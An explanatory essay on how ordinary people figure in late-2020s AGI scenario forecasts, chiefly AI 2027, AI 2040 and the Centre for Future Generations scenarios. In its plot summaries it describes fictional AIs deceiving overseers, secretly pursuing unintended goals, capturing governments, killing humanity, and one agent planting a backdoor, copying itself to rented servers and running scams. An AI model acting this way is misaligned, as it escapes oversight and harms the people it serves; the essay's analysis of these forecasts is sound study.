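# The public's role in late-2020s AGI scenario forecasts

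## What is an AGI scenario forecast, and what could the public do in one?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled humans. An AGI scenario forecast is a dated, step-by-step story of how such AI might arrive and what might follow. Forecasters aim for plausible detail, and readers can later check the story against events. The best-known example is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025). It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, month by month to one of two endings. Millions of people have read it, including US Vice President JD Vance, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who introduced a podcast interview with its lead author, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo.

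Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at every intellectual task. Most of these stories get there through an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI ability when AI systems do most AI research. Better AI speeds up the research, which produces still better AI. *AI 2027* expresses the speed-up as a multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that a company improves its algorithms as much in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. By September 2027 in the story, the multiplier is about 50, or roughly a year of progress every week. The story takes nine months to go from the first AI that can replace the best human programmer to superintelligence, which is less than half the two-year term of a member of the US House of Representatives.

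Companies, heads of government and the AI systems themselves take most of the actions in these scenarios. But voters, workers and customers appear too, and whatever they do is also a prediction about politics. A reader commenting on the blog of the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, pointed out that anyone who writes a concrete scenario has to decide, often without saying so, who may make decisions and who can overrule them.

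### Forecasts, proposals and fiction

A probability forecast gives the chance of one event without specifying how it would come about. For instance, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives around a 6 percent chance of "powerful AI" by early 2027, a date that the AI company Anthropic had predicted. With enough estimates like that, anyone can score the forecaster by checking whether about six in a hundred of the events rated at 6 percent happened. A scenario forecast commits to a specific sequence of events, usually without a probability for the whole sequence. That probability would be tiny anyway, because each added detail could turn out wrong.

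Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, described this approach to Filan (2026) on episode 50 of the AI safety podcast AXRP. The team tried to write what it thought most likely on the large questions (when AI automates human work, whether it ends up with goals its makers did not intend, and how far the government gets involved). It then filled in details it knew were each unlikely. Lifland thought the team had given the specific goals that the AI develops in the story a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 percent.

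Lifland pointed out that a scenario built from the likeliest outcome for each month ends up far too calm, and he suspects that *AI 2027* errs in that direction. If a wild event has a 3 percent chance of happening each month, the best guess for any single month is that it won't happen, but the chance of at least one over three years is 1 − 0.97³⁶, or about 67 percent. Strikes, sudden protest movements and election upsets are events of this kind. A quiet public in a scenario may therefore reflect the way the scenario was written as well as its authors' beliefs about the public.

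AI Futures Project also wrote *AI 2040* (July 2026), known as Plan A, a policy proposal in story form that the group describes as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox report that the authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Kokotajlo argued that it is still good to recommend the right thing to an audience that will probably not listen.

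The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of both stories, explained the ground rules of *AI 2040* in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The authors stipulate that America makes only good choices, while other countries behave naturally and try to thwart America when that benefits them. The American scenes, including their portrait of citizens, therefore show how the authors would like American politics to go and are weak evidence of how they expect it to go. Writing the story still tests the plan, through an exercise the group calls "scenario scrutiny", in which they write out what would happen after a government adopted a policy and see whether the policy survives. One of the authors told readers of the AI Futures Project blog that it is a mark against a plan, though not a fatal one, if it works only when some major actor behaves against its own incentives.

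A scenario forecast is harder to distinguish from fiction. Alexander rewrote several drafts of *AI 2027* to make them more engaging, and Lifland told Filan that this probably contributed a great deal to its success. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, by one reader's summary on the AI Futures Project blog, regards the result as narrative masquerading as forecasting. The complaint has some force, because vivid detail makes a story more persuasive but less probable. Unlike a novel, however, *AI 2027* gives dates and quantities, which the AI Futures Project later checked against events. In August 2026 it judged that reality was moving at roughly 70 to 90 percent of the story's pace. Kokotajlo had also written a shorter scenario, "What 2026 looks like", in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He got many things wrong in it but foresaw sweeping export controls on AI chips and training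 runs costing $100 million. These successes are mostly technical and economic, so they are little evidence of how well he understands voters.

### Writing a scenario

Work on *AI 2027* began in early 2024, more than a year before publication. Lifland told Filan that he wrote a first draft with some help from Kokotajlo. Thomas Larsen joined around mid-2024, and Romeo Dean worked part-time on computing power and security. The team wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then the next, and so on until it reached an ending. Then it discarded that version and repeated the process. This method requires each month to follow from the one before, a step that vaguer predictions tend to leave out.

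As outside checks on its drafts, the team used about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people, including dozens of experts in AI governance and dozens in technical AI work. The exercises were role-playing games in which participants played governments, companies and other actors, and acted out events turn by turn. The team also wrote numerical supplements, but not all of them shaped the plot. It forecast computing power early and used that forecast directly in the story. The forecasts of when AI would automate coding, and how fast it would improve after that, came later and mostly explained reasoning the team had already used, because moving the story by a year would have required a lot of rewriting.

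The team first finished the race ending, in which the company presses on and AI kills nearly everyone. It then wrote the slowdown ending, which branches off at a committee vote in October 2027. To write it, the team asked what would most likely leave humans in control from the same starting point. Lifland told Filan that one of several reasons for having two endings was a worry that a single one would make the team look more certain than it was. The team also spent a while trying to write a version in which the world slowed down for much longer than a few months, but couldn't find geopolitical assumptions that seemed realistic to them. That failure tells us something about how the team sees politics, but it doesn't prove that no such path exists.

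*AI 2027* also becomes less certain as it goes on. Through 2026, it relies heavily on extending straight trend lines. From 2027 on, it has AI speeding up AI research, and the authors warn that events become much harder to predict. AI's progress from the level of a research engineer to better than all humans could plausibly be about five times faster or slower than in the scenario. The scenes with the most public anger are set in the second half of 2027.

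Other writers have used a more mechanical method. For *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, staff at the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, listed 25 factors that could shape the course of AI and cut the list to nine. They turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster, which gave 512 possible combinations of answers. They discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, grouped the rest into about ten storylines and drafted each one year by year, with comments from 20 outside experts.

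CFG put "public backlash" on its long list but did not select it. The threshold was very high, requiring more than 70 percent of American, European and Chinese citizens to want to shut down AI progress completely. CFG classed backlash as an upstream cause that matters because it makes a halt or a treaty more likely. It also left out job loss, as a downstream result of how well AI works on its own. This is a reasonable way to keep nine questions independent of one another, but it means that no storyline starts from what the public does, even though popular anger can help explain a treaty that defines one.

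### When the authors expect AGI now

The title *AI 2027* has misled people about the dates. 2027 was the modal year, the single year its forecasters thought most likely, but their medians, the dates by which they gave AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving, were later. The median falls after the mode when a forecast has a long tail of later dates. Suppose someone gives AGI a 10 percent chance of arriving in 2026, 20 percent in 2027, 15 percent in 2028 and 10 percent in 2029, with the rest later or never. The mode is 2027, but the cumulative chance does not pass 50 percent until 2029. Kokotajlo recalled on the AI Futures Project blog that his own median at publication was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030 or 2032. The confusion was common enough that the group published a correction in January 2026, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

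The forecasts have since moved in both directions. By the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" was late 2029. An AI company reaches that milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved that median up to mid-2028. Rodriguez and Cox report that in July 2026 his median for a later milestone, the full automation of AI research, was the end of 2028. In the story, this happens in August 2027, so the lead author still expects something like his plot, about 16 months later.

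In August 2026 the AI Futures Project also settled what its forecasts assume, which it admitted it had left unclear. They now describe what happens if AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. The forecast dates therefore exclude any delay that citizens might force through their governments, and readers have to look to the scenario stories for the politics.

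### The works

- *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen, Dean and Alexander (April 2025), is a prediction. The authors thought the race ending the more likely of the two, and they recommend neither.
- *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, by CFG (2025), offers policymakers five families of scenario, most of them with paired endings. CFG does not present them as predictions and chose not to give them likelihoods.
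- "What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?", by Steven Veld (January 2026), is a scenario on the AI Futures Project blog about rivalry between several superhuman AIs.
- *AI 2040*, by Kokotajlo, Larsen, Lifland, Dean, Ryan Greenblatt and Brendan Halstead (July 2026), is a recommendation.

### What a public can do

The stories use two measures of public opinion. Net approval is the share of people who approve of something minus the share who disapprove. In July 2027 of *AI 2027*, 25 percent of Americans approve of OpenBrain and 60 percent disapprove, for a net approval of −35 percent. Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues. Three months later in the story, 20 percent of Americans name AI as the most important problem facing the country. The two measures can move separately, since a person can dislike AI companies and still vote based on the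 price of groceries. In August 2026, comparing its predictions with real events, the AI Futures Project called public salience its biggest error because its chosen survey showed no rise, though it wondered whether it had picked the right survey.

Citizen leverage is the set of means by which public opinion can reach the people in charge: votes, labor, purchases, taxes, protest and lawsuits. A scenario can describe public opinion at length even when the public has too little leverage to affect anything, so it is more useful to look at what happens to the main decision. In most of these scenarios, that decision is whether to keep building more powerful AI, how fast, and under whose control. The public can play any of four roles in it.

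| Role | What happens to the main decision | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Leaders take it without regard to the public. | A company trains a superintelligence in a sealed data center, and people in the nearest town hear about it a year later. |
| Placated | Leaders calm the public with something else and leave the decision alone. | After a month of marches over layoffs, the president mails every household a check, and the training run continues on schedule. |
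| A constraint on decision makers | Leaders keep their goal but lose time, options or freedom of method. | Afraid of losing the Senate, the White House waits until after the election to let an AI run the power grid. |
| Decisive | It comes out differently because of what the public did. | Voters elect a Congress that has promised to stop the largest training runs, and the new majority stops them. |

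A simple way to classify a story is to remove the public's reaction and see what changes. If the ending changes, the public was decisive. The public was a constraint if it only made the same ending slower or more awkward to reach. Placation can be expensive, and the checks in the invented example might do a lot of good, but they aren't what the marchers wanted. Secrecy is harder to classify. Leaders who hide a project because they fear the public have changed their behavior, but if secrecy doesn't set the project back, the public has constrained nobody and counts as absent.

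The public's role can also change during a scenario, so a public may be absent in spring and a constraint by autumn. A decisive public need not be cautious, since voters can decide the outcome by frightening a hesitant government into racing a foreign rival as well as by stopping the race.

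## What does the public do in AI 2027?

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain numbers its AI systems from Agent-0 to Agent-5, each more capable than the last. From January 2027 it keeps its best systems to itself, so ordinary people judge AI by the weaker products they can buy and by how those products affect jobs. For the first year or so they have little reason to worry. In mid-2025 they try assistants that can order a burrito or add up a month's expenses, share stories about the tasks the assistants get wrong, and mostly refuse to let them spend money without asking.

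### From the first protest to the summer of 2027

In AI 2027, most people have stopped expecting the hype to fade by late 2026. They accept that AI is the next big thing but disagree about how big. The stock market has risen 30 percent in a year. Junior software engineers are struggling because AI can do everything a computer science degree teaches, while people who know how to manage teams of AIs are earning a lot of money. Many workers fear that the next wave of AI will take their jobs, and 10,000 people join an anti-AI protest in Washington.

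The 10,000-person anti-AI protest takes up half a sentence. AI 2027 gives it no organizers, demands or consequences, and goes straight on to the Defense Department quietly hiring OpenBrain. The crowd is about one American in 34,000, and the 1963 March on Washington drew roughly 25 times as many people, so the protest looks like a sign of unease rather than the start of a movement. A footnote mentions more anti-AI protests on the news in 2027, again by people worried about their jobs. It lists these protests, along with AIs that claim to be sentient and people who fall in love with AIs, as things that would once have sounded like science fiction.

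In July 2027, OpenBrain announces that it has achieved AGI and releases Agent-3-mini, a cheaper and less capable version of its internal system. Agent-3-mini is still better than a typical OpenBrain employee, and its release leads to a surge of new apps and games. OpenBrain's net approval is −35 percent, with 60 percent disapproving and 15 percent unsure, because the public still sees AI as a plot by big technology companies to steal people's jobs. That month, 10 percent of Americans, mostly young people, consider an AI "a close friend".

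These figures are compatible, since people can depend on a product and resent the company that sells it. AI 2027 doesn't say how much the two groups overlap. But nothing in the story suggests that OpenBrain loses any customers because of the 60 percent, and investors are putting billions into startups that build on AI.

People are also confused. Enthusiasts are celebrating, skeptics are listing the things Agent-3-mini can't do, and everyone can tell that something big is happening, but they don't agree on what. AI 2027 gives two reasons for this in its earlier May 2027 chapter: very few people have access to OpenBrain's newest systems, and superintelligence sounds like science fiction. Academics, politicians and journalists underestimate the pace of AI progress too, and according to a footnote, most experts seem to have done so over the past decade.

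In August, the White House knows that AI is deeply unpopular (a footnote has OpenBrain's net approval falling toward −40 percent), but it also believes that it will lose catastrophically to China if it stops. So it tries to "placate" the public, as AI 2027 puts it, by offering job training and unemployment insurance and pointing to the booming stock market. It then concentrates entirely on the arms race. This is a sensible response because the public doesn't yet know that it has anything to complain about besides lost jobs, and a government can compensate people for those without slowing AI down.

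### The leak

In September 2027 OpenBrain's monitoring finds signs that Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning it has goals its makers did not intend. The company's safety researchers write a memo about it. In October a whistleblower leaks the memo to the *New York Times*, which runs it under the headline "Secret OpenBrain AI is Out of Control, Insider Warns". The public, hearing of Agent-4 for the first time, learns that it may be working against its makers, that tests show extreme abilities in designing bioweapons and persuading people, and that it could automate most white-collar jobs.

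The result is a massive backlash. The public was already suspicious, and Chinese and Russian propaganda bots, which have spent years trying to turn Americans against AI, add to the anger. AI 2027 doesn't estimate how much they add. Nobody in the story tries to dismiss the anger as foreign propaganda, which is perhaps surprising, because real officials would have an obvious motive to do so. The technology industry and the intelligence agencies argue instead that an arms race is under way, AGI is inevitable and America has to reach it first.

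In AI 2027, Congress subpoenas administration officials, OpenBrain executives and members of the team responsible for the AI's goals. Many legislators, especially in the opposition party, say stopping AI is their top priority. Some worry about job losses, others about misalignment or dangerous capabilities.

In a footnote to the slowdown ending, AI tops Gallup's list of the country's biggest problems for the first time, at 20 percent. The other four in five Americans name something else or nothing. If disapproval of OpenBrain has not dropped below July's 60 percent, at least two-thirds of the people who disapprove of the company don't name AI as the country's biggest problem.

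The public also gets angry before most families have suffered any economic loss. According to another footnote, unemployment has risen by only one percentage point in twelve months and remains well within its historic range, and economists are split on AI's effects. AI 2027 therefore predicts a backlash driven largely by fear and by the discovery of a secret.

The White House was already nervous before the leak because the speed of AI progress kept surprising it. After the leak, it sets up the Oversight Committee, a group of company leaders and government officials that will control the project. It tells the public that OpenBrain was out of control but that the government has established the oversight it needed. Officials also consider replacing OpenBrain's CEO but back off after "intense employee protests". These protests, by OpenBrain's own staff in defense of their CEO, are the only ones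 by Americans that change a decision in the story.

### The race ending

The two endings diverge when the committee votes on whether to keep using Agent-4. In the race ending, it votes to continue. A month later China, now three months behind and frightened of its own AI, offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause development. The American public mostly supports negotiating. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why he would stop while winning. He nods, and the race continues. After this, AI 2027 never again reports what most Americans want the government to do.

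The anger disappears within two months of the backlash, and by the end-of-year holidays people are extremely hopeful. The economy is growing very fast, partisan hostility has eased and people have impressive new apps on their phones. AI 2027 stops giving approval figures in this ending, so readers can't tell how far opinion has moved. People ignore the few who warn that Agent-5 is gathering power because earlier warnings about AI-enabled bioweapons, mass disinformation and stock market crashes never came true.

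Agent-5, a superhuman AI that secretly serves Agent-4's goals, is advising senior officials by December. The general public doesn't get access to it until 2028, so its persuasion doesn't fully explain the public's change of heart. In an appendix, AI 2027 says that it deliberately avoids claiming a superintelligence could convince anyone of anything, and that its plot would still work if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. This makes the officials' trust in Agent-5 easier to believe, but it leaves the public's change of heart thinly explained, since two months is very little time for an economic boom to reassure people who expected to lose their jobs.

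In 2028, once Agent-5 is available to everyone, people lose their jobs, but Agent-5 manages the transition so skillfully that they are "happy to be replaced". Many displaced workers move to special economic zones, where they earn very high pay building robot factories. People now mock AI safety advocates, some of whom admit that they were wrong. Others repeat arguments that sound like conspiracy theories, though they often mellow after long conversations with Agent-5.

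In AI 2027, humans realize by late 2029 that they are obsolete. Some work in the few niche industries that still sell things to the robot economy. Everyone else pretends to do a job or lives on a luxurious basic income. People know that the AIs could overpower them, but each week without a betrayal makes them more confident that there won't be one. People usually decide whom to trust by looking at past behavior, but that fails here because the AI, by now a merger of the American and Chinese systems called Consensus-1, has every reason to behave well until it is sure of winning. Most of the people who are still frightened turn to spectacular AI-made entertainment rather than post angry messages that nobody acts on.

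In early 2030 the robot economy runs out of room and expands into places where people live. AI 2027 says this would have sparked resistance earlier, but by now Consensus-1 has captured government and the media, and it gets permission with little trouble. In mid-2030 it releases biological weapons in major cities and kills almost everyone. Drones hunt down the few survivors, such as preppers in bunkers and sailors on submarines. AI 2027 never describes an uprising, even a failed one.

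### The slowdown ending

In the other ending, the committee votes to slow down, partly because of public pressure. The President and OpenBrain's CEO then assure the country that safety matters a great deal to them, but this does little to calm people. Some want AI shut down completely, some want to race faster, some beg the government to step in, and some blame it for the whole problem. Activists talk about a universal basic income and about open source, which would let anyone inspect or run the software. The public turns further against AI, and Congress sends a few payments to displaced workers.

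By February 2028, job losses are accelerating, and populists on the left and right are demanding stricter controls. In March, as the presidential primaries get underway, AI is the first thing on the public's mind, and "mostly they want it to stop". OpenBrain's net approval is around −20 percent, about 20 points better than in August 2027, when people knew less and were supposedly less angry. AI 2027 doesn't explain the improvement. OpenBrain may have earned some credit by slowing down, or people may have shifted their anger from the company to the technology and the government. It's also possible that nobody checked the later figure against the earlier one.

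The President announces in May 2028 that superhuman AI has arrived. OpenBrain's new systems are called Safer-1 to Safer-4, and in this ending the later ones have the goals their makers intended. The public gets a small version of Safer-4 with instructions "to improve public sentiment around AI". A footnote adds that nobody tells the public about these instructions. Any improvement in the public mood after May could therefore be partly due to the product, but *AI 2027* doesn't say how much. At first the product doesn't seem to help, because America and China are both building robot armies and more people now fear a future like the *Terminator* films.

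The main shift in public mood comes in July, when the United States and China agree to a treaty. It gets "a rapturous welcome" on both sides of the Pacific. Americans, who have long felt that AI was inflicted on them, feel optimistic for the first time in years. Looking back from September, AI 2027 lists three things that had upset people in March: the government seemed to be hiding things, AI was threatening their jobs, and the military buildup with China was frightening. Since then the administration has released more information and the buildup has slowed. In this ending, policy changes as well as prosperity win the public over, which makes its change of mood much easier to believe than the one in the race ending.

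But the people cheering the treaty don't fully understand it. The American and Chinese AIs have privately agreed to divide the resources of space between them, and AI 2027 calls the published treaty a decoy "suitable for public consumption". The treaty does give both countries nearly everything they want, and Safer-4 tells the White House the truth about it, but nobody tells the voters.

The public comes closest to the scenario's central issue in September 2028, when people at campaign town halls ask the Vice President who controls the AIs. He alludes to a group of national security experts and technocrats but gives no details. His opponent demands more information and wants Congress in charge. The Vice President replies that Congress would be much too slow. The exchange leaves the public "mostly mollified".

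In October of the slowdown ending, people are again losing their jobs and happy about it. AI 2027 describes this in almost the same sentences it uses for 2028 in the race ending, changing little besides the AI's name. The AI running the economy follows human instructions in the slowdown ending, but in the race ending it will eventually kill nearly everyone. The public has much the same experience in both and can't tell which one it is in, so its contentment is no evidence, within the story, that things are going well.

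The Vice President wins in November, and over the next few years poverty ends while inequality soars. Many people settle into consumerism, while others turn to religion or a hippie-style rejection of consumer goods. Everyone has a superintelligent advisor on their phone, which tries to answer honestly "except on certain topics". The government runs a surveillance system that some would call dystopian, and the AI's skill at public relations "smooths over a lot of possible dissent".

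In an appendix, the authors consider whether this can last. They think people would by default learn how much power the Oversight Committee has, because cheap AI would help them investigate, and would demand that the power return to democratic institutions. The committee would then have to give way or subvert democracy, perhaps by allowing the public to use only AIs that hide the truth. The authors consider both outcomes plausible. But they think the main power struggle would most likely already have happened in 2028, so the public's demand might come two years too late. Outsiders might still not know in 2030 who had won.

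One popular movement in AI 2027 ends with the fall of a government, though it is hard to say how much the protesters contributed. Around 2030, pro-democracy protests spread in China, the authorities' own AI systems sabotage the crackdown, and a bloodless coup leads to elections. The superintelligences had been planning the coup for years, and drones help carry it out.

### Who is missing

The full text, with its footnotes and appendices, leaves out most of the organizations through which people normally put pressure on the powerful.

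| Missing from the action | The closest the text comes |
|---|---|
| Labor unions and strikes | OpenBrain employees protest to keep their CEO. |
| Consumer boycotts | In the race ending, some of those with early access to Agent-5 refuse to use it, and rivals who do use it outcompete them. |
| Churches | Some people turn to religion in 2029 of the slowdown ending. |
| Courts | A footnote explains why they can't stop OpenBrain, and the committee expects them to object if it decides the 2028 election. |
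| Lawsuits | In the slowdown ending, rival companies agree not to sue when the government shuts down their AGI projects. |
| State governments | A footnote mentions that the White House could help OpenBrain by preempting state legislation. |
| Named citizens | Unnamed members of the public ask a question at town halls. |

The last of these is partly a matter of style, since the story's President, Vice President and CEO have no names either. But the story does describe the private thoughts of people in power. The President worries that AIs may flatter and then betray him, as people have done, and some committee members fantasize about taking over the world. Ordinary people appear mainly as percentages, crowds and moods, so the reader never follows one person who loses a job, joins a march and then changes her mind.

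AI 2027 explains the limited role of the courts and Congress by describing both as too slow, too divided or deferential to the President, and too poorly informed. Unions and state legislatures might also be too slow, because organizing a national strike or passing a law usually takes longer than the three months between the release of Agent-3-mini and the leak. But AI 2027 doesn't make that argument, and it is weaker for the earlier part of the story. The Washington protest takes place almost a year before the leak, which is long enough for a union to negotiate over AI, a state to pass a law or a town to fight a data center, but nobody in the story tries any of these.

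The pace of events doesn't explain why OpenBrain's researchers don't strike, either. AI 2027 estimates in an appendix that, in June 2027, the company's research would slow by 50 percent if all its human researchers left. They would lose this leverage within months as the AIs improved. The researchers know that these are the last months in which their work matters, and they spend that time working in shifts around the clock to keep up with the AIs.

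## How do other scenarios portray ordinary people?

Workers in *AI 2027* don't strike over AI, customers don't boycott it, and the public hears of the most important system from a leak. Some of this goes differently in other scenarios. *AI 2040* has voters who can find out nearly everything about how companies build AI. Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents five scenarios, each with one opening and two endings, in which people variously refuse to use AI, resign from AI research and march in the streets. In July 2026 Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, added a short and gloomy story in which public anger helps to bring on a disaster. It appears in an essay, Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*

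### Angry voters, then rich ones

In *AI 2040*, life in 2027 and 2028 is much as it was in 2026. Kokotajlo described those years in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Other professions follow software engineering, where people still have jobs, often very well-paid ones, but spend much of their time managing AI agents. The effects on the labor market have only begun. Even so, AI becomes the main topic of the 2028 presidential campaign. As in *AI 2027*, people object to AI before most of them have lost anything to it.

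The scenario labels the next president's main options with letters. Under Plan D, the companies keep racing. Under Plan C, America gives up a few months of its lead over China to make AI safer, and under Plan B it also sabotages Chinese projects to gain time. Plan A is the deal with China to slow AI development, and Plan S shuts development down. Kokotajlo thinks large parts of the public in the story would call for Plan S, which goes further than the scenario recommends. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, by the blogger thezvi, says the scenario's authors sympathize with a shutdown but think it would be unstable and hard to get buy-in for. They must mean buy-in mainly from governments and companies, since they expect so many ordinary people to favor it already.

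When the President chooses Plan A, most people find the current path unacceptable, though the AI companies are happy with it. He has also started to worry about what will happen to him once he leaves office and the world changes. Astral Codex Ten adds another cause, a run of alarming AI systems that convinces the government it is losing control. It is therefore hard to tell how much voters contribute to his decision. A frightened president might have called Beijing even if voters were indifferent, but he would have had less political cover for taking on the AI industry. Public opinion at least makes it politically harder to keep racing, and it may be decisive. The public has no part in the negotiations, which Kokotajlo imagines as hundreds of officials on each side in constant contact, like the American and Soviet staffs who planned operations together in World War II.

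After the deal, the public knows far more than it does in any version of *AI 2027*. Companies have to publish how they train their models and what their research computers are doing, but customers' conversations stay private. Kokotajlo compares the result to the ingredient label on food. Anyone can find out which values a company is putting into its AIs. Rivals in several countries also catch up, so no company has a secret system far beyond what its customers can use, and a whistleblower would have little left to leak.

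Few voters would read a training log, so in *AI 2040* voters, politicians and journalists consult AI forecasting tools to work out which policies would succeed. Alexander presents these tools as the scenario's explanation for how America suddenly finds the political will to solve its problems. People in the race ending of *AI 2027* also trust an AI advisor, with fatal results. *AI 2040* relies on published research and competing suppliers to keep the advice honest. These are real safeguards, but a voter chatting with an advisor would struggle to tell which of the two scenarios they were in.

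In the 2030s, the American and world economies grow so fast that governments agree to cap growth at one doubling a year. By 2036–37, only 8 percent of Americans have paid work. A citizen's dividend, a regular payment to everyone out of the wealth AI produces, replaces lost wages. People live in new apartments built by robots. Unlike in the race ending of *AI 2027*, the strangest factories stay inside special economic zones, away from people's homes.

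Kokotajlo is more confident in his predictions about apartments than in those about politics. He expects political factions to be "totally destroyed and rebuilt", with some ideologies fading and others forming around ideas that AIs discovered. He cites the Industrial and Scientific Revolutions as a precedent, since they changed people's religion and politics as well as their wealth. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed him, asked whether people could keep up. He replied that people would still think at their usual speed while the AIs thought a hundred times faster, so society would change at a rate in between, which would feel very fast to people and hopelessly slow to the AIs.

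These rich citizens can no longer use strikes as leverage, because a general strike doesn't stop much if 92 percent of people have no job. Kokotajlo worries that governments have less incentive to care about citizens who no longer contribute to the economy. The public in *AI 2040* therefore depends on its votes and on the transparency rules to keep the influence it had in 2028.

It is also unclear how much the public influences the final decision. Around 2040, once researchers are very confident that the AIs are trustworthy, governments let them control things like nuclear weapons, while human leaders keep charge of ordinary policy. Alexander writes that each country either gives its AIs its own values or lets companies and individuals choose, and the AIs then settle any conflicts by bargaining in ways that people can't follow. After a decade of openness, the public ends up in much the same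 position as the crowds who cheer the treaty in *AI 2027*, except that it has had years to argue about the values beforehand.

### A frightened public gets a pause

Among the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios, *Diplomacy* gives the public the largest role. One of its starting assumptions is that near-miss incidents, job losses and digital insecurity mobilize citizens across countries, and that their concern drives governments to act.

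In September 2027, a fictional American company called FrontierAI releases Nova, a personal agent that can work across a user's devices. People are more afraid than impressed. Young professionals wonder whether their skills still matter, while teenagers talk casually about a future without work. A few months later, FrontierAI discloses that Nova has escaped. A user had told it to make quick money from cryptocurrency. Nova found a backdoor it had planted while helping the company's engineers with security, copied itself to rented servers and ran scams that brought in about $140,000. A nonprofit noticed that several scam campaigns shared linguistic quirks, and journalists uncovered more of the story.

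The escaped model's fraud involves only $140,000, but people ask what the next model might do. The US President, "following his political instincts", calls on American companies to pause new deployments. Within months, governments meet in Washington and agree to pool money for research on AI safety. A year earlier, one company had published a paper in which its own model nearly copied itself to an outside server. That paper worried technical experts, but politicians ignored it because it was hard to understand and few people were thinking about the issue. The later escape also did actual harm, but public fear is probably the main reason the fraud reaches the top of the diplomatic agenda.

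Work on more capable AI resumes after the summit, and some people respond by refusing to use AI. These "AI-refusers" grow from a niche group into the millions, holding gatherings without technology and supporting businesses that promise human-only service. By early 2029 their boycott has begun to influence policy debates in Europe, but it hasn't stopped automation from showing up in national economic figures. *AI 2027* has no comparable consumer boycott.

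In February 2029, another company, EthosAI, announces that it can't make its newest model safe enough to release. It asks the American and Chinese governments to ban models above a certain level, including those that companies use only internally. The two presidents instead stop companies from releasing more capable models to the public but let internal development continue. They present this as a breakthrough while privately recognizing its limits. So public fear of AI helps produce a rule under which companies and governments have much better AI than citizens do, the gap that Kokotajlo's team wrote *AI 2040* to avoid.

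In *Diplomacy*, the public delays releases more than it delays research. Which of the two endings follows depends on whether researchers learn to detect and prevent deception by AI, not on the public. If they do, dozens of countries sign a treaty that licenses a few companies, and the public mood recovers. Governments vote each year on how capable the licensed systems may become, while many people worry about the companies' power. If researchers fail, people grow disillusioned with their governments, and FrontierAI's chief executive persuades the US President to let a limited number of research agents run inside secure government facilities. *Diplomacy* describes this President as "newly inaugurated" in July 2031, two and a half years after the last regular inauguration, so it probably wasn't written with much thought about elections.

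### Protests with little effect

The Centre for Future Generations warns in the introduction to its five scenarios that many people underestimate how strongly society might resist AI. Protests occur in every scenario except *Diplomacy*, but none of them slows the development of more capable AI.

Public pressure fails most clearly in *Arms race*. In 2026, the US government starts a secret project with the three leading AI companies. Only 200 trusted employees and officials know about it, and other company staff hear vague lies. In 2027, the President of the European Commission, furious about new American trade restrictions, hints in public that the project exists. Officials and executives then defend it at congressional hearings while revealing almost nothing. People in several countries demonstrate for more openness, with little effect.

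Some researchers and engineers do more than protest. Professors resign, technology workers change jobs to avoid military work, and activism causes trouble at companies with government contracts. They have the most leverage, and *AI 2027* depicts no similar refusal. But by the end of 2027, AI systems write most of the American project's software, so each resignation harms the project less than it would have a year earlier. In one ending, America and China go to war over Taiwan. In the other, a Chinese threat to use nuclear weapons forces America to pause some of its military AI programs. The public has no part in either decision. In the second ending, many people stop investing in their careers and spend more time with their families.

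In one ending of *Plateau*, a scenario in which AI mostly runs into technical limits, the public protests too late to stop a powerful AI agent from spreading. A company called OmniAI publishes the agent's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone can download it. Civil society groups call for regulation, warning that nobody will be able to take the model back. Governments decline, partly because free models help them provide public services cheaply. In December 2027, outsiders remove the safeguards, and criminals use the model to attack shops, logistics networks and local governments. The wider public is furious with the whole industry, and crowds protest in major capitals, but copies of the model are already all over the internet. The American, European and Chinese authorities later ban the publication of large models. The attacks alone would probably have led to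 the ban, so it's hard to give the protesters credit for it.

In *Take-off*, the scenario with the fastest progress, a much worse incident leads to less AI policy. Terrorists use a downloadable model with no safeguards to help make a virus, which they release at an airport. Officials contain the outbreak, but several travelers fall ill and a few die. People who already felt left behind by AI protest in the streets. Governments crack down on laboratories, monitor wastewater for viruses, speed up vaccine development and require ultraviolet disinfection in public buildings. These are sensible measures against the next virus, but more companies go on to release superintelligent models. The measures placate the public by protecting it from one use of AI, without giving it any say over AI itself.

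The few deaths in the airport attack lead to less government action than Nova's scams. One reason is that Nova acts on its own, whereas terrorists plan the attack, so officials can treat the attack as a problem with laboratories. Governments also have less room to act by then, because nobody can recall the downloaded models and companies that use AI are rapidly outcompeting those that don't. The scenarios' starting assumptions matter more than either reason. *Diplomacy* starts by assuming that public concern drives governments, and *Take-off* starts by assuming that the race overrides safety. The outcomes illustrate these assumptions but aren't evidence of which one is right.

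### Customers and the companies they depend on

In *Big AI*, people influence events mainly through what they buy. Five American companies offer agents that manage groceries and schedules, and two sell video calls with artificial people designed to flatter. Families and psychologists worry about young users who prefer these companions to human relationships, but the number of users keeps rising. Companies give discounts to customers who let them record how they use the agents, then train the next generation of agents on the recordings. These customers are helping to build systems that will compete with them for work, though they probably don't think of it that way.

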